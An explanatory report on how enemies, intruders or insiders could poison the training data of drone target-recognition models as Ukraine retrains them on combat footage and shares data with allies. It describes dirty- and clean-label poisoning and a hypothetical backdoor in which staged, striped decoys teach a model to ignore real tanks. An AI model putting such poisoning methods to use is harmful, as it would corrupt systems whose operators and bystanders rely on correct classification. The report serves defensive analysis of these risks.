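# Data poisoning risks when militaries retrain drone targeting models on frontline footage

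## How drone target recognition works and what data poisoning means

A target recognition model is an object detector, which is software that finds objects such as tanks, trucks or other drones in an image, draws a box round each and names its class. Ukraine, Russia and other countries train such models partly on combat video. Vehicles change during a war, with new paint, added armour, nets and decoys, and a model that nobody updates finds fewer and fewer of them. Developers therefore collect and label new footage and retrain the model. The retraining cycle is the time from one released version to the next, including data collection, labelling, training and testing. The fresh batch is the newly collected footage added to the training data in one cycle.

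Data poisoning means deliberately changing training data so that the resulting model errs in a way the attacker wants. *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) discusses corrupting data as a possible military strategy. Frontline footage is unusually exposed to poisoning because the enemy can arrange part of what the cameras record without breaking into any computer.

### From a video frame to a drone in flight

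Suppose a reconnaissance drone films a tank at the edge of a wood. Most frames of the video are nearly identical, so a person or a program first selects a few worth keeping. A labeller then draws a rectangle round the tank and picks a class from a list. The stored label consists of a class name and four numbers for the position and size of the box. This label is the only thing that connects these pixels with the word "tank", so if the labeller picks "truck", training will push the model towards classifying the tank as a truck.

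Labelling by hand is slow, so many teams use model-assisted labelling, in which an existing model proposes boxes and classes for new footage and people check all, some or none of the proposals.

The labelled frame then goes into training. Developers usually take a model already trained on a large collection of everyday images and continue its training on their own, smaller set, which is called fine-tuning. The model is a network with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. For each image it outputs boxes and classes, and the training program measures how far these are from the labels and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. It repeats this over the whole set many times. In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, fine-tuned two versions of YOLO, a widely used family of fast object detectors, to detect military vehicles.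 They made 30 passes through their training images, and their whole collection held only 1,456 pictures of civilian cars, military trucks and military tanks. A small set is enough to redirect an existing model, which helps an army that needs to retrain quickly, but it also means that each image has some influence on the result.

A drone has limited computing power, so developers usually compress the finished model. A common method is quantization, which stores the model's weights with fewer bits. Storing them as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit numbers, for instance, cuts the memory they need to about a quarter. According to *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025), YOLO26 loses almost no accuracy when quantized and can then run on small boards such as Nvidia's Jetson Orin.

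Drones carry boards of this type in combat. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reported that Ukrainian investigators found a Jetson Orin module with unencrypted object-recognition software in the wreckage of a Russian drone. In flight, the model processes each new frame and returns boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. Depending on the system, an operator sees the boxes on a screen or the guidance software steers towards one of them.

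### Measuring how well a model works

Developers test a model on a held-out test set, a set of labelled examples used only for testing. Suppose the test set shows 100 tanks, and the model draws 90 boxes marked "tank", 80 of which are on real tanks.

- Precision is the share of the model's boxes that are right: 80 out of 90, or 89%. Low precision means strikes on the wrong objects.
- Recall is the share of the real tanks that the model finds: 80 out of 100, or 80%. Low recall means missed tanks.
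- F1 combines the two in one figure, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which here gives 2 × 0.89 × 0.80 ÷ (0.89 + 0.80), or about 84%.

Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which a poisoned model makes the error the attacker wanted. If the attacker wants the model to label tanks with a certain painted pattern as trucks, and it does so for 20 out of 50 such tanks, the rate is 40%.

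That 40% is hard to interpret without the error rate on unpainted tanks. If the model also labels 5 out of 50 unpainted tanks as trucks, then 10% of tanks would have been labeled trucks anyway, and the pattern accounts for roughly 30 of the 40 percentage points. In experiments by Liezenga and colleagues, the poisoned models had trained on so many false labels that they often misclassified ordinary images about as frequently as images with the attacker's pattern, so the false labels did harm whether or not the pattern worked.

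F1 and attack success rate can change independently. A model can get a good F1 on a test set in which no tank carries the trigger pattern, but that test doesn't measure how often the attack succeeds.

Studies of object detection often also report mean average precision (mAP), which averages precision over different levels of recall and then over the classes. In mAP@.5, a predicted box counts as correct when its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

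### Why models go stale

A model works best on images that resemble its training data. Distribution shift is a difference between that training data and the data the model processes in use. A change of season, a new camera, a different flying height or a new paint scheme can cause it.

Detectors can lose much of their accuracy on images unlike those they were trained on. *SDD-YOLO* (2026) covers detectors that look for small drones from the ground. Models pre-trained on public drone images scored below 40% mAP@.5 on a new and harder image set, while the study's final model reached 86.0%. Part of this gap comes from a change in the network's design to suit tiny targets, but a version without that change reached 82.3%, which suggests that suitable training mattered more.

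The enemy can cause such a shift by repainting its equipment. *Камуфляж «зебри»*, Chapple's article on Russian "zebra" paint, quotes the view that a pattern missing from a drone's database will make the drone less effective. The usual fix is to film the new pattern, label the footage and retrain the model, ideally before the enemy repaints again. Developers therefore want retraining cycles of weeks, and each new batch of footage mostly shows things the enemy has recently changed.

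### One decoy tank, four different problems

Evasion, labelling error, data poisoning and distribution shift are easy to confuse, partly because a single object can cause all of them. Take a full-size plywood tank that the enemy has put in a field. (Decoys are common enough in this war; Miller (2026), in *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones*, describes mannequins in trenches.)

A drone flies over a plywood decoy, and its model draws a box marked "tank" around it. This is called evasion, in which a misleading input fools a finished model without any change to its training data. The damage would be limited to one wasted munition if the footage stayed out of the next training set.

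Suppose a labeller cannot tell plywood from steel at that distance and marks the decoy as a tank. This is an honest labelling error. Model-assisted labelling makes it more likely, because if the current model classifies the decoy as a tank, the labeller sees "tank" already filled in. Training on the frame then makes the next model slightly more likely to classify plywood decoys as tanks. The frame is enemy-influenced data, meaning footage whose content or label the enemy has affected, whether or not the enemy meant to affect training. It is not poisoning, because the enemy only wanted to draw fire.

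The same frame with the same label becomes data poisoning if the enemy built the decoy to have it filmed, labelled as a tank and used in training. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines data poisoning as controlling a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying samples, and staging a scene is a way of inserting them. Because the image file is identical in both cases, someone who examines it may find that the label is wrong but can't tell from the image whether the enemy intended it to be used in training.

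Distribution shift can occur without wrong labels or any attempt to defeat the model. For example, if the enemy replaces plywood decoys with inflatable ones because they are easier to carry, and the training data contain nothing similar, the model's precision changes. Shift and evasion can coincide, as when the enemy picks a new paint scheme because it defeats the model.

Shift and poisoning may both first appear as a fall in recall, but they require different responses. A developer should add recent footage as fast as possible to correct for shift, but should hold it back until someone has examined it if they suspect poisoning.

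### Dirty labels, clean labels and backdoors

Dirty-label poisoning uses false labels. An attacker with access to the files could, for example, label several hundred tanks as trucks, and the model would then associate the features of tanks with trucks. In clean-label poisoning, the labels look correct and the attacker relies only on the content of the images. Liezenga and colleagues consider this more realistic because the attacker needs access only to the raw data. But it is harder to carry out, because the change must escape human notice and still affect training. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that are poisoned.

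An attack on an object detector can aim to make it assign the wrong class, put a box in the wrong place, draw many false boxes, or draw no box.

A backdoor is learned behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. An attacker can plant one using dirty or clean labels. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later input. A distant hacker would struggle to meet that requirement. An army may be able to, because it decides how its own vehicles look and can show a pattern to the cameras one month, then paint it on other vehicles the next.

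Liezenga and colleagues similarly suggest that an adversary might fix printed patches to vehicles or buildings that it expects the defender to film. In their experiment, however, the attacker also changed the labels of the patched images, which soldiers in the field could not do. They would need to stage a scene that poisons the model even when it is labelled correctly. For example, they might set out a row of decoy tanks, all with the same white stripe. Careful labellers would recognise the plywood and correctly mark each tank "decoy", but the model may still learn that a white stripe means "decoy". The soldiers could then paint the stripe on real tanks to pass them off as decoys. This hypothetical attack would fail if labellers missed the decoys or if the model picked up some other feature of the plywood, but it shows that accurate labelling does not by itself rule out poisoning.

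### Who can influence the training data

The attacker with the least access controls only what stands in front of the camera, not which frames the developers select or how they label them. MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, counts access to the physical environment where data is collected as one form of access to a model. If the attacker can also recover readable recognition software from a crashed drone, it may be able to test paint schemes and decoys on the model and use only the most effective ones in the field.

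Someone who can alter files or labels has far more precise control. An intruder in a storage server could insert images, delete inconvenient ones, swap classes or use dirty labels. Liezenga and colleagues assume, but did not test, that strict cyber security makes it unrealistic to inject invisible noise into military images. That assumption may hold better for a ministry's data centre than for laptops and memory cards near the front.

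Insiders already have legitimate access. A labeller can falsify labels, and an engineer may also be able to change the training code, the test set or the finished weights. Hershkovitz's *Data Poisoning Primer* (2026), a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, distinguishes insiders with a grievance, who tend to do conspicuous damage, from those recruited by a foreign service to plant subtle, lasting faults. In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), the US Army lawyer Aaron Conti proposed that the United States poison its adversaries' military AI. He judged that using a compromised engineer on the other side would be the riskiest method and the most likely to succeed.

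A compromised supplier or partner can introduce the fault through a pre-trained model, a software library or shared data, and everyone who builds on that product inherits it. Hershkovitz calls this a one-to-many risk. *Ukraine War Videos Become Training Ground for Military AI* (Zavadska, 2026) reports that one shared training dataset, open to NATO and Ukrainian users, has taken in more than 500,000 hours of drone footage.

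Fast retraining probably most helps an enemy who can poison the data only by staging what the cameras see, because each cycle takes in new footage from places where it can do this. If developers shorten the cycle by checking less, they are also less likely to catch staged scenes. Intruders and dishonest labellers benefit from hurried checks too, but they could also do their damage in a slow cycle. An attack through a poisoned pre-trained model depends least on speed, since developers need to adopt the model only once and the poisoning may survive several rounds of fine-tuning.

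### No confirmed case in public

As of early December 2026, searches of public sources turn up no confirmed case of anyone poisoning a fielded military model. Hershkovitz's four main cases are a Microsoft chatbot, manipulation of Wikipedia and a public image dataset, a Russian-linked propaganda network and a medical study of drug doses. *Understanding Adversarial AI* (Arif, 2025), an article on the Australian defence website The Forge, still describes such attacks as hypothetical. Inside Telecom's *US Military Employs Data Poisoning as New AI Weapon* asserts that the United States already uses the method, but its account closely follows what Conti had only proposed, so it should not count as evidence of an operation.

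The silence is weak evidence that nothing has happened. An attacker has reason to keep quiet because the victim, once alerted, could discard the poisoned data and return its drones to an earlier version of the model, a step known as rollback. Conti's proposal relies on covert action, which by definition the government does not acknowledge, and the Lieber Institute article describes poisoning through human agents as nearly impossible to attribute. The victim also has reason to keep quiet, since announcing the attack would reveal to the enemy that it had worked.

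The victim may also never find out. Hershkovitz argues that a well-made backdoor leaves accuracy on ordinary test data within about 1% of normal, that its trigger will not be in the test set, and that the eventual failures look like a model going stale. A less skilled attack may be easier to notice. The one Liezenga and colleagues tried on military vehicles damaged ordinary performance so badly at its more successful settings that they thought it would probably be noticed. Even then, a force whose models go stale every few weeks would naturally respond to a drop in performance by collecting more footage from the same front and retraining.

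## Ukraine's path from combat video to an updated model

Enemy-influenced data can affect a new model only if it gets from a drone's camera into a training set. Ukrainian officials and developers have publicly described much of this route, often to attract partners, but they give more detail about the amount of data than about how anyone checks it.

### DELTA, Vezha and the drone feeds

Most of the training footage comes through DELTA, the Ukrainian military's battle-management system. DELTA takes in video, photographs, sound and text from the front and gives commanders and soldiers a shared map of enemy positions on their phones and tablets. It was receiving tens of terabytes a day, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Kateryna Bondar's March 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington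 think tank. A year later, Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* reported that Ukraine had more than 9,000 drones in the air.

People cannot watch all of this footage. DELTA's streaming tool, Vezha, lets several operators watch the same live feed and log events such as a tank's position or an artillery strike. They add a screenshot and details, and the event appears on the map. Software ranks the feeds by the number and intensity of events, so a flight over an empty field moves down the list. In early 2025, according to CSIS, people still did most of the classifying and logging. The Vezha team also ran recognition software on recorded footage, but only for hard cases such as low-resolution or high-altitude video, because the analysis used so much computing power.

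The ranking may affect what later models learn. If a vehicle is hidden so well that the software doesn't detect it, its feed gets less attention, and annotators are less likely to draw a box round the vehicle. A row of decoys has the opposite effect because it makes a feed look busy and moves it up the list. This is an inference, since CSIS does not describe how frames get from Vezha into the training data. If it is right, the dataset will tend to lack examples of the camouflage that the next model most needs to learn.

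The team behind OCHI, a separate system, created it in 2022 to show commanders video from all nearby drone crews on one screen. They began storing the video once they realised it could be a useful record of the war. By December 2024, OCHI had gathered 2 million hours of footage from more than 15,000 crews, according to *Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models* (Hunder, 2024). It was adding five or six terabytes a day, according to the same Reuters report in Shepparton News.

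Those figures are out of date but still circulate. *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026) gives almost identical ones for the data portal that Ukraine opened to allies in March 2026, which is probably a mix-up. The defence ministry names DELTA as the main source of its training data and does not mention OCHI, so it is unclear whether OCHI's footage reaches the ministry's models. If developers use such an archive, they may be labelling a tank years after a crew filmed it, when nobody remembers whether it was a plywood decoy.

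### Avengers and its 5 million frames

A team within the DELTA project built a recognition system called Avengers, and the team and the dataset behind the system share that name. The work began in 2022, when volunteers labelled video from fixed cameras along major roads that Russian vehicles were using. After the Russian army withdrew from northern Ukraine, its vehicles moved much less freely, and both the cameras and the models trained on their footage became less useful. The team switched to drone footage, in which the angle, resolution and size of objects varied far more, so the withdrawal led to a large distribution shift in the data.

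The figures published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence have grown since then, although they don't all count the same thing. The ministry's undated announcement *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly* gives 12,000 detections of Russian vehicles and equipment a week. In the ministry's *Over 50,000 video streams monthly* (2025), deputy minister Yurii Myronenko referred to streams from fixed-wing drones. By August 2026 the system was processing more than 100,000 streams a month from drones in general, according to the ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. The same announcement describes a dataset of 5 million labelled frames showing tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and aerial targets such as Shahed attack drones. In September, Livingstone's *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (2026)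 put the total at more than 5 million.

The ministry also states that the system detects 70% of all enemy targets in real time, and *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) repeats this figure. The figure resembles recall, but the ministry doesn't explain how it counted the targets the system missed, and it gives no figure for false detections.

UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?* traces the recall figure to a 2025 ministry statement, which also gave a detection time of 2.2 seconds per object. Recall may have held steady while Russia changed its camouflage, or the ministry may have reused an old number. Either way, an average over all targets could hide a sharp fall in recall for one type of vehicle with one paint pattern.

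### Who labels the footage

In 2022 no commercial product could classify Russian equipment in drone video, so the Avengers team had to create its own labelled data. The ministry had too few people for this, so volunteers and private companies helped. To keep the labelling consistent, the team wrote standards for matters such as resolution, season and metadata. CSIS calls the result a "universal military data set". According to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025), which draws on an interview with Bondar, volunteers were still uploading and labelling much of the data in March 2025, though they had to use the government's tags and categories.

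Later that year Myronenko described a dedicated team of specialists who continuously label the videos, thousands of which arrive every day. He did not mention volunteers, but they may still have been involved. He also called the dataset "verified" without explaining the term. It might mean that a second annotator checks every label, that someone confirms where the footage came from, or only that the files meet the standard format. A second annotator might notice a truck labeled "tank", but could be fooled by the same plywood decoy as the first.

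CSIS reports that the Avengers team developed models to help its annotators, so at least some of the labelling is model-assisted. It does not report what share of labels begin as a model's proposal or whether people check every proposal. The volume of video alone creates pressure to automate. If 3,000 videos arrived in a day and an annotator spent ten minutes on each, the work would take 500 hours, or more than 60 eight-hour shifts.

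Developers outside the ministry face the same bottleneck. One who builds AI drones for Ukraine's National Guard and goes by "Walrus" told Euromaidan Press that cleaning and labelling data, along with training, always takes the most time and money. In his experience, the quality of the data and labels matters far more than that of the model. Other developers complained to the outlet that footage varies widely in quality, and much of it remains scattered across units and databases. Labelling is therefore an obvious place for a team short of time to save some, but it is also when a person has the best chance of noticing something odd in the picture.

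### Points for recorded strikes

DELTA also records more than 6,600 hits a day, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. Ukraine rewards drone units for hits they can prove, under a scheme often called e-points. A unit submits video of a strike, reviewers decide what it shows, and the unit exchanges its points for drones and other equipment. Some types of target earn more points than others.

The ministry's descriptions of Avengers do not mention these clips as training data. The clips would be an obvious source, though, since each comes with a claim about what the drone hit and a reviewer's decision on that claim. If developers do use them, the incentives could affect both the labels and the mix of clips. A crew that has hit a blurred shape under a net has a reason to report it as whichever type of vehicle earns more. Two crews may submit video of the same strike, or one may hit a vehicle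 that another unit destroyed a week earlier. Crews have no reason to submit their misses, so the clips would mostly show vehicles that drones could find and hit, and few whose camouflage worked.

Reviewers have a reason to look for false claims, so a clip that has passed review may be labeled more accurately than ordinary footage. But a reviewer mainly needs to decide whether the drone hit the target and what the target was, while an annotator also needs to draw an accurate box around the target and mark every other object in the frame. A convincing decoy could deceive both of them, and the crew would gain nothing by pointing it out. All these errors can occur without the enemy thinking about training data, although an enemy that knew which targets earned the most points would know which decoys were most likely to attract crews.

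### Small models trained on small datasets

Many Ukrainian developers deliberately train small models on small datasets. They usually start from a free, open-source model and fine-tune it for one task, one type of camera or even one sector of the front. They keep the models small partly because a drone that will fly only once carries a cheap computer. The Avengers team also found that several specialised models analysed drone footage more accurately than a single general one. The same tank looks quite different from a reconnaissance drone at high altitude and from a small strike drone near the ground, so footage from one may be of little use for the other. Small models are also cheaper to retrain when the enemy adapts.

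CSIS lists three sources for these small datasets: a company's own combat missions, social media, and selected parts of the ministry's larger dataset. One company, ZIR, trained its model entirely or largely on open-source data. The model runs on a module about the size of a bar of soap that can lock on to a target from a kilometre away. Its classes include tanks and infantry as well as civilian cars and minivans, so confusing one class with another could have very serious consequences.

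Dataset size matters for poisoning because a fixed number of staged frames makes up a larger share of a smaller set. If the enemy gets 50 staged frames into the data, they would be 0.001% of 5 million frames but 5% of 1,000. The size of the central dataset offers less protection than it might seem to, because developers filter it. If a company requests only winter footage from one type of camera at one altitude, and receives 5,000 frames that include the 50 staged ones, the poisoning rate is 1%.

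Recent footage is harder to check when it shows a new paint scheme. A developer can compare a new picture of an ordinary tank with thousands of older ones, but has no earlier examples to compare with the first pictures of a new scheme. These pictures all show vehicles the enemy painted recently, and it may have wanted drones to see some of them.

Social media gives the enemy even more control. Breaking Defense describes volunteers searching Telegram, a messaging app, for photos and videos of Russian vehicles. Someone who posts a clip chooses the angle, resolution and caption, and can edit every pixel first, whereas a soldier who stages a scene in a field has to hope that a drone films it from a useful angle and that someone selects the frame. If the annotator relies on the caption to identify the vehicle, the poster has in effect chosen the label too. For a developer who trains on such clips,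 there is little difference between an enemy who controls only the scene and one who controls the file.

Developers' options have changed since CSIS described these practices. In 2026 the ministry opened Avengers Labs, a platform for training on its dataset, to Ukrainian companies under licence. The ministry argues that a private company could hardly build a dataset of similar size and quality. Access to it should make clips from Telegram less attractive. Some developers also work with much larger collections. Merlin Hipp, whose German company Lancelot Systems operates in Ukraine, told Euromaidan Press that its AI had trained on "millions" of videos. But small models are still better suited to cheap onboard computers. Livingstone also reports that the ministry delays releasing its data to protect soldiers, so a company that wants footage of last week's camouflage may still have to rely on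 its own.

### How often developers retrain

Accounts of Ukraine's drone war often give timescales in weeks, but these rarely refer to retraining a model. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months* concerns battlefield technology in general. CSIS reports that an adversary can copy a drone's design within weeks and that fitting ZIR's module to a new type of drone takes several weeks to a month, but both figures are for hardware. UNITED24 Media reports that a technology can go from an idea to a real-world test within weeks. That is closer to a software release, but it refers to whole products, and a first test may come long before units receive anything.

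A software release does not necessarily include a retrained model. A company can improve the flight control without changing the recognition model's weights, or replace only the weights. Ukrainian firms often sell their software separately from the drone, which makes such partial updates easier.

CSIS reports only that engineers retrain the models "frequently" on new operational data. The ministry adds to the dataset daily, but engineers could be training a new model on it every week or every six months. Drones do not retrain themselves in flight. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* still described training a model for new conditions as work that people had to do.

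The closest sourced figure for how long it takes to update a model with new combat data is for Zvook, a network of microphones that detects drones and missiles. When a new weapon appears, Zvook's team needs about a week to collect enough recordings, then trains the model and upgrades all the stations remotely. CSIS does not say how long the training and upgrades take.

Collecting enough images might take longer. In the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), the engineer Todd Humphreys estimated that a model would need thousands of images of vehicles with Russia's new striped paint. A developer in a hurry could get 3,000 frames from 100 seconds of video at 30 frames a second. But those frames might show only two or three trucks, so the model would learn the new paint from a tiny sample that the enemy had left in view.

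Retraining cycles of weeks are therefore plausible, but this is an inference, because neither CSIS nor the ministry gives dates for successive versions of any model. The interval probably differs between the central Avengers system and a small company that fine-tunes a model for one brigade.

### Training, testing and release

Myronenko explained in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI* that developers using the ministry's dataset submit their training and validation code to a secure platform, which runs it on the data they need. They cannot copy or extract the footage. The platform follows NIST guidelines, and large firms audit its security every year. The ministry also checks each company for Russian owners, managers and business interests.

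These measures mainly protect secrecy. They make it harder for an intruder to steal or alter files, but they do nothing about a staged scene that a Ukrainian drone filmed and a Ukrainian annotator labelled in good faith. They may make such a scene harder to find, because a developer who cannot freely browse the frames is less likely to notice anything strange in them. The ministry also anonymises the data. If that removes the place, date and unit, a developer could not tell that 40 odd-looking frames all came from the same field on the same afternoon. The ministry could still check this if it keeps the original records, but the public descriptions of the platform do not mention any search for poisoned data.

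For testing, the Avengers team built a validation dataset that does not overlap with the training data. If a model is supposed to detect a certain tank, the test images show it in different colours, in bushes, and under camouflage or an anti-drone net. This helps check for distribution shift but is less useful against a backdoor, because the testers would not know to include its trigger. The two datasets may also show the same scenes even if they share no files. If two drones film the same row of decoys, and one video is used for training and the other for testing, both labelled "tank", the test will count the model as correct when it identifies the decoys as tanks.

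A company then installs the finished model on drones in encrypted form, so that Russian engineers cannot easily extract it from a wreck. Some systems also require a PIN before each mission. These measures help against poisoning as well as copying, because they make it harder for the enemy to test paint schemes on a captured model. They would not help much if the enemy could guess which open-source model the developers had started from and test on that instead.

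A faulty model could spread quickly. By March 2025, dozens of drone manufacturers had adopted guidance modules made by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company. Dozens of military units now use the company's autonomous drone, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). Replacing a faulty model on a central server such as Vezha's should be fairly simple. Finding and updating thousands of drones already stored near the front would be harder, and neither CSIS nor the ministry describes a rollback procedure.

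The consequences also depend on how much a person still decides. In the systems Bondar described in 2025, an operator chose the target and the software flew the last 100 to 1,000 metres. Myronenko told UNITED24 Media that the operator still decides whether to engage. But the ministry's August 2026 announcement lists another common use, in which a drone enters an assigned area, detects a target autonomously and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". In that case, there may be nobody to notice that the target is a decoy, such as a plywood tank.

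### Where enemy-influenced data could enter

The table includes tampering by intruders and insiders as well as scenes that the enemy stages.

| Stage | What could go wrong | Publicly described check | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filming | The enemy stages a scene or repaints vehicles | None aimed at training data | Do crews pass on their suspicions about decoys? |
| Choosing footage | Decoys attract attention, and well-hidden vehicles drop out | People logged most events in 2025 | How do frames get from Vezha into the dataset? |
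| Social media | The enemy posts edited clips or false captions | Standard tags for data in the ministry's dataset | How many companies still train on such clips? |
| Labelling | Annotators accept a decoy or a model's wrong proposal, or an insider falsifies labels | Written standards and a dedicated team | What does "verified" mean? |
| Storage and training | An intruder or insider changes files or code | Closed platform, yearly audits and company vetting | Does anyone search for poisoned data? |
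| Testing | The test set repeats a staged scene or lacks the trigger | Separate validation dataset with camouflaged vehicles | Who updates it, and how often? |
| Release | One faulty model reaches many units | Encryption, which protects the model but doesn't reveal faults in it | How quickly can units return to an older version? |

Checks are weakest at the start of the process, where the enemy needs the least access, but Ukrainian forces already collect some information that could expose a staged scene. The thermal camera on the Skydio X10D, an American reconnaissance drone used in Ukraine, can detect heat from a recently run engine, which an ordinary plywood tank lacks. The Kyiv Independent describes a training exercise in which another reconnaissance drone photographed its target from every angle. Such pictures could expose a decoy, because one that looks convincing from above may look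 much less so from the side. A crew may also see a "tank" burn like wood after a strike. An annotator could use any of these clues, but only if someone attaches them to the frame before it enters the training set.

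## Data shared with companies and allies, and similar programmes in other countries

Since January 2026 Ukraine has let more than 100 of its own companies train models on military data, and it has agreed to admit foreign ones. At least one American company also offers combat footage outside the government's platforms. A staged scene that gets past the annotators can now affect models whose developers have never been near the front and may never see the frame.

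### The Brave1 Dataroom

Brave1, a government-backed cluster of defence technology companies, opened the Dataroom in January 2026. It is a closed computing environment where companies train and test models on military data. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*, it runs on software from Palantir, an American data-analysis company, and began with visual and thermal images of aerial targets that service members had collected. The first aim was to help interceptor drones autonomously find and destroy Shahed attack drones. Gosselin-Malo (2026), in *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*, reported that only Ukrainian companies could use the Dataroom, mainly because the data was sensitive. Each company must pass a security check first.

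By June more than 100 companies had access to the Brave1 Dataroom, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. In *Battlefield Data for AI*, Manuel Herranz, the founder of the data company Pangeanic, cites a Reuters report that companies were training just over 80 models through Brave1 in May. Some of those models may never reach a unit, so neither figure shows how many are in use.

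Russia can also stage footage of aerial targets by changing the shape or paint of the drones it launches at any time. But Ukrainians can usually examine the wreckage of a drone they shoot down, unlike a plywood tank behind Russian lines. Annotators could use the wreckage to correct a label if someone links it to the right video. The ministry's descriptions of the Dataroom do not mention this step.

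### Opening Avengers Labs to allies

On 12 March 2026 the Ukrainian government adopted Resolution 310, the legal basis for letting companies and foreign governments train models on the defence ministry's data. Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) covered the announcement the same day. Companies and foreign governments get access through Avengers Labs, which is separate from the Dataroom. Press reports sometimes confuse the two. For instance, UNITED24 Media's *500,000 Hours of Ukraine Combat Footage* describes the Dataroom as open to international partners.

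The law firm Asters summarised the terms in *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector*. A company sends the ministry a proposal with proof that it meets the criteria, and the ministry reviews it within 30 days. The two sides then sign an agreement that sets out where and for how long the company may use the platform, whether it pays, what it must keep confidential, how the ministry will monitor it, who is liable for breaches, and whether subcontractors may take part. Foreign defence authorities can gain access through a treaty or a separate agreement.

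Asters lists no term that covers the accuracy of labels or the origin of footage, and none that requires the ministry to warn users if it later finds contaminated data. The list is not exhaustive, so individual agreements may include such terms. If they don't, a company could train a model on staged footage and keep selling it because the ministry discovered the staging but didn't tell the company.

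The ministry announced the first licences in August. By 25 September more than 30 Ukrainian companies were using the platform, and three products tested there were being used in combat, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Britain to test drone AI on Ukraine's Avengers Labs platform*.

On 24 August 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy signed an AI partnership that promised Britain access to Avengers Labs in return for help from British universities and technology companies. A month later, Livingstone reported, the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform. It especially wanted technology that keeps working when a drone loses communications or satellite navigation. An operator cannot overrule a wrong classification once the communications link is lost, so a fault in the training data could do the most harm in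 these products.

A defence source quoted by Janes (2026) confirmed that Britain was also considering using the data for decision support and target identification. One early pilot instead combines Ukrainian data with buried fibre-optic cables to detect intruders at a British defence site. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* lists airports, prisons and railways as possible later users. The pilot does not put a target recognition model on a drone, but it shows that Ukrainian data can be used far from the front.

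Officials call Britain the first foreign partner on the platform. Antoniuk notes that Ukraine had announced a similar partnership with Germany in April. Livingstone writes that Ukraine had already shared training data with allies, but not the infrastructure for training on it. The controls on Avengers Labs do not cover any copies of the data those allies may have received.

### Which controls protect secrecy and which protect integrity

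Secrecy means outsiders cannot see or take the footage, while integrity means the files and labels are correct and nobody has tampered with them.

| Control | Effect on secrecy | Effect on integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Developers submit code, and the platform runs it | Keeps the footage out of their hands | Can stop them altering files, if the platform blocks changes to the data |
| No downloading or copying | Makes leaks and resale harder | None directly, and outsiders have no copy to compare if a file later changes |
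| Anonymised data | Hides units and places | Can do harm by removing provenance |
| Delayed release | Protects soldiers still in the area | Helps only if someone uses the time to recheck labels |
| Checks on owners and managers | Keep out companies with Russian ties | Lower the risk of a hostile insider, but cover the company more than each employee |
| Yearly security audits | Find weaknesses that a thief could use | Find weaknesses that an intruder could use to alter files, but not staged scenes |

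The delay could give the ministry time to correct mislabelled footage before any partner trains on it. Suppose a Ukrainian crew films what looks like a row of tanks in May, and a British company can train on the video from July. By then, another crew may have struck one and seen it burn like wood, or ground troops may have reached the field and found decoys. Neither the ministry nor Livingstone says how long the delay is or describes such a recheck.

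UNITED24 Media also does not specify which NIST guidelines the platform follows. NIST has published guidance on both ordinary computer security and attacks against machine learning. An auditor checking passwords, access logs and encryption would have no reason to check whether frames are labelled correctly.

Companies receive only part of the data. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that Ukraine tailors access to each company's needs and keeps control of the full database. Ruslan Prylypko of Aerorozvidka, a volunteer group that helped develop Ukraine's drones, told CEPA that a company building a Shahed interceptor needs thousands of pictures of Shaheds and none of tanks or trenches. Sharing data this way is sensible for training and secrecy, but it removes useful comparisons. If a company asks only for tanks, it won't see frames labelled "decoy", so it can't notice when the same plywood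 vehicle is labelled "tank" in some frames and "decoy" in others.

The download ban has a political purpose too. Steckler and Winter-Levy argue in *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (2026) that Ukraine would lose bargaining power if it handed over the videos. Because partners can train on the videos but not download them, they must keep dealing with Kyiv to get new data. Ukraine therefore has a reason to keep the ban even if partners offer to store the footage securely.

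Keeping the dataset secret indirectly helps protect it from poisoning, and each company that held a full copy would increase the risk of theft. An enemy with a copy could see which vehicles appear in few pictures and which decoys annotators had accepted as real. It could then stage scenes where a few frames would have the most influence on the model.

### Looking for poison without seeing the footage

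Suppose a British company trains a model on Avengers Labs and tries it on a training ground at home. The model finds ordinary tanks but classifies those with a white stripe as decoys, which the company would discover only if it tested a striped tank. If the company had the files, an engineer could view every frame with a white stripe and might soon notice the same row of plywood tanks filmed from 60 angles. On the closed platform, the engineer would have to write and submit a program to search for white stripes, and the results might not be useful.

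It is not clear that the platform would run such a program. The official quoted by UNITED24 Media mentioned only training and validation code, and Asters lists the uses as training, configuring and testing models and assessing their quality. Neither mentions programs that examine the data itself.

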